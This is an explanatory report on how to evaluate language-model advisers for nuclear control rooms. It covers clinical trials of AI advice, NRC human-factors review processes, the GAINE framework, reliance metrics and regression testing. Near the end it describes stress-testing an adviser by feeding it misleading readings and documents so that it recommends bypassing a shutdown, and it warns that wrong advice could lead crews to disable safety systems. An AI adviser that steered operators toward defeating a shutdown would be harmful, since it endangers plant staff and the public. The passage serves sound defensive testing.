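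These results suggest that software can predict where people will struggle with a screen. The study didn't compare performance with and without the advice, so it doesn't show that the advice helps. KRAIL can take up to 150 seconds to assess a complex situation, which would be acceptable for the leaking tank but not for a fast upset.

None of these nuclear studies reports a comparison of licensed operators with and without a language model's advice.

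### An adviser in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Kenya, has tested a language-model adviser with clinicians treating real patients. Its tool, AI Consult, checks the notes that clinical officers type into patients' electronic records. Clinical officers are practitioners with a three-year diploma who provide much of the country's primary care. AI Consult grades its findings green, yellow or red by severity and alerts the clinician only when it finds a problem. According to ReachMD, clinicians kept full responsibility for decisions and patients did not see the interface.

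*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reported that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. These gains depended on fitting the tool into clinicians' normal work and encouraging them to use it, so a clinic that simply gave its staff the same model might not see them.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) followed with a randomised trial that assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Both groups used the same record system, with the tool disabled for one group, as ReachMD explains. The trial tested the effect of having the adviser, not of any particular feature of its interface.

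Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. The groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, one of which had 329 patients in the AI group and only 24 in the other. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that AI lowered the odds of failure by 23%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the result is consistent with either a useful benefit or none. Epocrates reports that detecting a modest benefit in such clinics would take more than 100,000 patients.

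Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits gave the AI group better ratings for diagnoses, treatment plans and notes. Yet the trial found no clear difference in how clinicians prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs. This may be because the reviewers judged the written record, which a clinician can improve to satisfy the tool without treating the patient differently.

The trial also shows how clinicians responded to the most serious warnings. A panel reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts:

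| Panel's rating of the advice | Outputs | Clinician's response | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 | Followed fully | 195 |
| Neutral | 40 | Followed partly | 573 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | Did not follow | 232 |

The table counts the panel's ratings and the clinicians' responses separately, but the totals show the minimum number of good outputs that clinicians did not fully follow or rejected. Clinicians fully followed only 195 outputs, so at least 723 of the 918 good ones were not fully followed. Even if clinicians rejected all 82 outputs that the panel rated neutral or worse, they must also have rejected at least 150 good ones. The panel considered the clinicians' choices unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases.

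The main problem here was that clinicians did not follow good advice. Some may have had reasons that the panel could not see in the notes, such as a patient who couldn't pay for a test. The alerts may also have recommended too much at once, or come after the clinician had settled on a plan. The trial can't show which of these happened, because every clinician in the AI group had the same kind of alert.

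AI Consult used GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026). A clinical officer interviewed there credited the tool with helping her catch a condition in a child she would otherwise have sent home. OpenAI has since released several newer generations of models, most recently GPT-6 Astra, and one of them might give better advice. But the panel already rated about 92% of GPT-4o's outputs as safe and appropriate, so for red alerts, changing how clinicians receive and use the advice seems likely to help more than changing the model.

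### Deliberately wrong advice

Two randomised trials deliberately gave doctors wrong advice from a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes one that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes the other, which used a newer model and tested whether warnings could reduce the harm. In both trials, doctors with training in AI worked through six written cases and could choose whether to consult the model.

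| | Trial in Pakistan | Trial of warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 44 | 72 |
| Model | GPT-4o | ChatGPT-5.1 |
| Cases with wrong advice | Three of six for one group, none for the other | Three of six for both groups |
| What differed between the groups | Whether the advice contained errors | Whether warnings came with the advice |
| Effect on average score | 73.3% with errors, 84.9% without | 7.6 percentage points higher with warnings |

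Patel, a doctor who writes the newsletter *AI-Rx*, reports average scores for the trial in Pakistan that differ by 11.6 points, but also gives the reduction as 14 points, probably after a statistical adjustment. Only half the cases contained errors, so if the doctors did equally well on the rest, the loss on the cases with errors would be about 23 to 28 points. Patel also reports that the accuracy of the doctors' first-choice diagnosis was 18.3 points lower.

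NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that the doctors had completed a 20-hour course in AI and that about 70% consulted ChatGPT. Neither the course nor the freedom to ignore the model was enough to prevent the harm. However, every doctor had access to advice, so the trial can't show whether those with faulty advice did worse than they would have with none. The comparison group's advice was also free of errors, which no real model can guarantee.

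The trial in Pakistan is evidence that wrong advice can mislead trained doctors. It varied the content of the advice but not the interface, so it doesn't show which interface design would protect them. OpenAI has since released newer models, but this matters less here than in the Kenyan trial, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves and the result doesn't depend on how often GPT-4o makes mistakes.

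Differences between the tasks may explain why doctors in Pakistan followed bad advice on written cases while clinicians in Kenya neglected good advice in the clinic. A written case contains all the information the doctor will get about the patient, and following the advice has no practical consequences. In a clinic, the patient is in the room, tests cost money and the alert may contradict a plan the clinician has already made. Acting on advice at a working plant also has consequences, such as stopping the pump that line B cools, so results from written cases may overstate how readily operators would act on advice.

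### Did the warnings work as a display?

Among these human trials, only the trial of warnings kept the advice the same and changed what users saw alongside it. One group saw ChatGPT's recommendations alone. The other also saw the model's accuracy on a standard benchmark and a green, yellow or red light rating each case. Each rating was the average judgement of three language models from different families.

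The 7.6-point gain is encouraging, but it may have come from the extra information in the warnings rather than from the coloured lights. Three other models had assessed each recommendation, and only the group with warnings saw their ratings. A sentence such as "three other models doubt this diagnosis" might have worked as well as a red light. To isolate the effect of the display, researchers would have to give everyone the same ratings and vary only how they were displayed.

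The researchers also gave doctors both warnings together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. The benchmark figure was probably the weaker warning, because it described ChatGPT's usual accuracy, whereas the researchers had made half the advice in the trial wrong. A doctor who relied on a high benchmark score would have trusted the model too much. Doctors could at least use the case-by-case rating to pick out the recommendations that needed checking.

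That rating may work less well outside the trial. The researchers deliberately added errors to ChatGPT's advice, and other models had a fair chance of detecting them because they had not made the same mistakes. Some real errors come from missing information or from tendencies that many models share, and in those cases the light could be green for a wrong diagnosis.

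## How can an advisory interface be tested?

Engineers test an advisory interface in two ways. In verification, they compare the design with written requirements, such as the criteria in NUREG-0700. In validation, trained operators use the complete system in realistic situations while testers measure their performance. For the leaking tank, engineers can verify that the screen shows the pressure in line B and labels the leak as an inference, but they need a validation trial to find out whether operators look at the pressure before closing the valve.

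### The NRC's review process

The US guide to both is the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, third revision 2012). It covers a developer's whole human-factors programme in 12 parts, whereas NUREG-0700 describes a good interface. Six parts come before the design: setting up a qualified team, reviewing experience with earlier plants, dividing functions between people and machines, analysing tasks, deciding on staff, and identifying the human actions that matter most to safety. Three more cover the interface, the procedures and the training. The last three are verification and validation, installation, and monitoring of operators' performance once the plant is running.

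Verification begins by checking that the interface provides everything operators need according to the task analysis. Mistakes in that analysis can carry through to this check. If the analysts forgot a sampling valve, for example, a screen with no information about it would pass. Reviewers also record a discrepancy when a screen contains something no task requires, because clutter can distract operators.

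The developer then compares the screens with human-factors guidelines. A single departure counts as a discrepancy, even if every other instance complies. The developer may argue for leaving a discrepancy uncorrected, but must correct any that directly affects safety. In January 2026 the NRC published a fourth revision of NUREG-0700, so a new review should check any criteria quoted from the 2020 edition against the new revision.

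Validation comes after the developer has resolved the significant discrepancies. Several of the NRC's rules make it harder for a developer to set an easy test:

- The scenarios should not lean towards textbook accidents, cases that are simple to run or cases that everyone expects to end well.
- The participants should be people who will use the interface, such as licensed operators. They should not belong to the design organisation, have taken part in earlier evaluations or owe their place to being the best crew.
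- Nobody on the validation team should ever have worked on the design.
- If the developer submits its plan in advance, the plan should specify the scenarios and the pass marks.

Setting the pass mark before the test is especially important for an adviser, because a developer who measures ten things and chooses the pass mark afterwards can nearly always find a measure on which the adviser did well.

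### Scaled reviews for advanced reactors

The NRC wrote NUREG-0711 for large water-cooled reactors with conventional control rooms. Some advanced reactors may have few operators or none on site, so the full process could demand more than the risk justifies. The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) therefore sets out five steps for fitting the review to the plant:

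1. **Characterisation:** describe the plant, how people will run it and which human actions matter to safety.
2. **Targeting:** choose the features that may need review, such as the tank's adviser.
3. **Screening:** choose which of the developer's activities to examine for each feature, such as the task analysis and the validation trial.
4. **Grading:** choose the standards to apply.
5. **Assembly:** settle the final scope, methods, staff and schedule, including any trials that NRC staff will watch.

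For a licence to operate a plant under the new Part 53 rule, reviewers should normally cover three activities: dividing functions between people and machines, planning staff, and identifying important human actions. Validation is not among them, so a reviewer who considers an adviser unimportant might leave its trial out of the review. That would usually be a mistake for a language-model adviser, because the NRC's reasons for targeting a feature for review include uncertainty from limited operating experience, and language-model advisers have hardly been used in control rooms.

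Such an adviser is also difficult to grade. The NRC tells reviewers to fill gaps in its guidance with industry standards, but a standard for computerised procedures won't help much with a model that answers the same question differently at different times.

### GAINE, a framework for language models

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose tests for language models in nuclear work. The framework, from Idaho National Laboratory, combines three types of evaluation with four phases in a system's life. Benchmarking, the third type, compares a system with its rivals or earlier versions. The table applies the framework to the tank's adviser.

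| | Data | Development | Deployment | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification:** is it built right? | Is the leak procedure in the library the current one? | Did the developers train and configure the model as specified? | Does the adviser withhold leak diagnoses during start-up? | Does it still withhold them a year later? |
| **Validation:** does it work as intended? | Do the example cases include an open sampling valve? | Does the model diagnose simulated leaks correctly? | Do operators deal with leaks well when they use it? | Do they still do so a year later? |
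| **Benchmarking:** how does it compare? | Are the records as complete as those for similar plants? | Is the model better than the last version? | Do crews do better than with the old rule-based adviser? | Has performance drifted? |

Each of the 12 cells has a "system" method, which runs automatically, and a "human" method, in which people judge the results. For validation at deployment, the system method is automated readiness testing and the human method is a test with users in their normal workflow. Software can run thousands of cases overnight. Boring and colleagues want people involved where there is no objective measure of correctness, where a plausible answer may hide a lack of knowledge, and where a model performs badly only in certain contexts.

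In work on MIRACLE, a small language model that finds and summarises nuclear documents, automated scores did not always match human ones. This is a practical reason to use both, since a system can do well on standard tests and still have shortcomings when people use it.

GAINE is most useful for finding tests that a developer has forgotten. It names families of methods but doesn't give specific measures or pass marks, and Boring and colleagues expect usability to need separate guidance. Its use of "validation" could also mislead a buyer. In NUREG-0711, validation of the integrated system always includes operators, but GAINE also uses the word for automated tests. A vendor could therefore truthfully call an adviser validated before any operator had used it, so a plant should ask who took part in the validation.

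### A trial for the leaking tank

A trial of the tank's adviser needs a full-scope simulator and several crews of licensed operators. The crews should practise with the adviser on cases that aren't in the test until their results stop improving. The four kinds of case below are invented.

| Advice | What has happened | What the adviser shows | A good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Line B is leaking | "Probable leak in line B" | Check the pressure, then isolate the line |
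| Wrong | A technician has opened the sampling valve | "Probable leak in line B" | Ask staff in the plant, and leave line B open |
| Missing | Line C is leaking | Nothing, because the testers have suppressed the message | Notice the rising make-up flow and find the leak |
| None needed | The crew is filling the tank | Nothing | Carry on |

Each crew should work through all four kinds of case both with the adviser on and with it off. Without the cases where it is off, testers can't tell whether wrong advice leaves crews worse off than no advice. The Pakistani trial of doctors lacked this comparison. A crew can't search for the same leak twice, so each case needs two matched versions, for example on different lines. Half the crews should have the adviser for the first version and half for the second. The NRC prefers deliberate balancing like this to random assignment, because chance evens out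 differences only when there are many crews.

To test time pressure, half the cases could give crews the usual 33 minutes before the make-up valve reaches its limit, and the other half could use a larger leak that gives them only ten. Crews will telephone people outside the control room, so the testers who answer need scripts. If an operator asks whether anyone has opened the sampling valve, the tester playing the technician should always say yes, but should never mention it unasked. Otherwise one crew may solve the case because a tester was more helpful.

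Testers can also bias the results without speaking. The NRC warns that they may drop subtle hints or score crews in ways that favour the design, and that participants may try to produce the result they think the testers want. It cites *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) for more on these biases. In this trial, whoever scores the recordings should not know which advice was wrong until afterwards.

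A language model's answers vary, so to compare two screens fairly, testers should record the advice beforehand and show every crew the same text. But operators then can't ask their own follow-up questions, and being able to ask them is much of the reason to use a language model. The plant therefore needs a second round of tests with the live model, in which the testers save every answer and accept that the advice will differ somewhat between crews.

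The main measures might be:

| Measure | How to take it | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Result for the plant | Did the crew deal with the real fault in time, and did it stop the pump needlessly? | Pass or fail |
| Detection | Minutes from the first rise in make-up flow until an operator mentions or investigates it | Pass or fail |
| Checking | Which readings the operators opened before they acted | Diagnostic |
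| Situation awareness | Answers to a scripted call from the "shift manager" about what is happening and what will happen next | Diagnostic |
| Workload | Operators' ratings after each case | Diagnostic |

Pass-or-fail measures determine whether the plant can accept the design, while diagnostic measures help explain a failure. If crews stop the pump needlessly and the recordings show that nobody opened the pressure reading, the designer knows what to examine first. The telephone call replaces freezing the simulator to ask questions, because a measure should disturb the operators as little as possible and a call from a manager is normal during an upset.

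Each pass mark needs a basis. The 33 minutes is an engineering requirement. The cases without the adviser provide a benchmark, so the plant could require crews to find suppressed leaks at least as often with the adviser as without it. Neither helps set a workload limit, which is mostly a matter of expert judgement.

### Two measures of appropriate reliance

To measure reliance, the testers ask for the operator's own diagnosis, show the advice and then ask for a final diagnosis. Two shares summarise the cases in which the operator and the adviser disagreed and one of them was right:

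correct switching = wrong answers that the operator changed to the right advice ÷ all cases where the operator was wrong and the advice right

correct holding = right answers that the operator kept ÷ all cases where the operator was right and the advice wrong

Suppose the operators work through 100 cases with these results:

| First answer | Advice | Cases | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 30 |
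| Right | Wrong | 20 | 12 |
| Right | Right | 35 | 35 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 |

Correct switching is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and correct holding is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The operators started with 55 right answers and finished with 77. The advice was right in 75 cases, so they would have scored 75 by always following it, and their own judgement added only two right answers.

A designer needs both figures because a change to the screen can easily improve one while worsening the other. For example, a stern warning on every message might raise correct holding to 80% but lower correct switching to 50%. Operators would then correctly hold in four more cases but fail to switch in ten more, leaving a total of 71 correct decisions.

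Leaving out the cases where the operator's own answer and the advice were both right also matters. If the testers counted them, the operators would seem to have followed right advice in 65 of 75 cases (87%), although they had already reached the answer themselves in 35 of those cases.

With 12 out of 20, the true rate of correct holding could plausibly lie anywhere between about 39% and 78%. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 80%, a trial needs around 80 such cases for each screen, or 320 runs per screen if a quarter of all runs produce one. The testers could shorten the trial by making the advice wrong more often, but the crews would soon notice and stop trusting it. Short diagnostic exercises are a cheaper way to collect enough cases, with full simulator runs reserved for the most important ones.

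Research on cognitive forcing suggests that asking operators for a first answer may itself make them less likely to accept wrong advice. If the real screen doesn't ask for one, the testers should measure reliance in a separate session so that the question doesn't affect the main trial. Neither share covers faults that the adviser fails to mention, because there is no advice to accept or reject. Testers can check for those by comparing crews with and without the adviser. If crews find 18 of 20 leaks with the adviser off, but only 13 of 20 with it on and set not to report them, they may have begun to rely on the software to watch for leaks.

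### What 60 successes can show

Suppose the crews handle 60 cases with the adviser and make no serious mistake. If the chance of a serious mistake is *p* in each case and the cases are independent, the chance of 60 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^60. The highest failure rate still consistent with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.049

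Having no failures in 60 trials is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 5%. A single failure would raise that limit to nearly 8%. The cases may also not be independent. Ten crews with six cases each provide less information than 60 separate crews, because a crew that misreads the screen once will probably do so again.

Bye cites a rate of around one in a million for nuclear process control, which is nearly 50,000 times lower. The comparison is loose because he doesn't specify whether the rate is per demand, per hour or per year. Even so, demonstrating such a rate would take about three million error-free runs. At 45 minutes each, they would occupy one simulator continuously for more than 250 years.

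The safety claim therefore has to rest mostly on conventional systems. Suppose the trial supports a claim that crews with the adviser mishandle at most 5% of leaks, and that a separate automatic shutdown fails once in 10,000 demands. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same leak is at most:

0.05 × 0.0001 = 0.000005, or five in a million

Nearly all of this protection comes from the shutdown. Engineers have established ways of making shutdown systems dependable. Bye lists diverse equipment, analogue backups and formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about how software behaves.

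The multiplication is invalid if the same fault defeats both the adviser and the shutdown. If both use the same level gauge, a stuck gauge could mislead the adviser and keep the shutdown from acting. Wrong advice could also persuade the crew to bypass the shutdown. Bye proposes "confinement", which means restricting an AI system's inputs and outputs so that engineers can test it for its intended use. An adviser with no connection to the valves is still not fully confined, because its advice reaches an operator who can open, close or switch off almost anything.

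A trial can help even though it can't prove a failure rate of one in a million. Testers can give crews wrong advice designed to tempt them into delaying or disabling the shutdown, and count the design as having failed if any crew does either. They could also feed the adviser misleading readings and documents to try to make it recommend a bypass.

### Testing again after an update

Under NUREG-0711, a plant modification needs a new validation trial if it may change operators' tasks, make those tasks more demanding, or affect the interface and procedures in ways that could worsen performance. A minor change to operators' tasks may not need one if it is expected to have little effect on workload or errors. When a trial is needed, it can concentrate on the tasks that the modification affects. Similarly, Boring and colleagues say that a slightly refined version of an established language model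 may need only a limited set of tests to confirm that it hasn't got worse.

It is hard to tell which updates are slight. Engineers can usually estimate how much a small change to a pump will matter, but the effect of a small change to a language model's standing instructions is harder to predict. Adding "be concise", for example, could remove the warning about the sampling valve from every answer. The plant should therefore classify an update by how much the answers change, which it can find out only by running the automated tests after every update.

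| Change | Automated tests | Expert review | New trial with operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | All cases, several times each | Every diagnosis that changed, and a sample of the rest | Yes, unless the advice is practically the same |
| New standing instructions | All cases, several times each | Changes in warnings, order and length | If operators would see or do something different |
| Revised leak procedure | Leak cases, plus a sample of others | Does the advice match the new text, and has the old text gone? | If the operators' steps change |
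| New screen, same model | Do the right values appear in the right places? | Comparison with the guidelines | If operators would find or check the advice differently |

When a document is revised, testers need to cover other subjects as well as its own, because the new version can displace other passages in the model's search results. For example, after a change to the leak procedure, the adviser might stop finding the instructions for a drifted meter.

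A short set of tests can easily miss a new fault. If an update introduces an error that affects 2% of cases, a test of 60 randomly chosen cases would miss it about 30% of the time. The test set should include every error the plant discovers in service, along with the cases that misled operators in the original trial.

Small losses can also build up over successive updates. If the plant accepts any update that loses no more than one correct diagnosis out of 200, ten updates could each pass and together leave the adviser with ten fewer correct diagnoses than the version the operators tested. Each new version should be at least as good as the one in the last full trial, and the plant should repeat that trial once the two versions differ substantially.

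The best people to test an update are operators who have used the old version at work but did not take part in its validation trial. They have habits that newcomers lack, such as ignoring a warning that used to be false. The NRC calls the harmful effect of old habits on new equipment "negative transfer" and wants modifications to be tested for it.

Finally, the plant has to confirm that the installed system is the one it tested. NUREG-0711 requires this comparison for the interface, procedures and training. For a language-model adviser, the comparison should also cover the model version, the standing instructions, the document library and settings such as temperature. If the vendor can change the model without notice, the plant can't make that comparison, and the trial results may no longer apply to the installed system.
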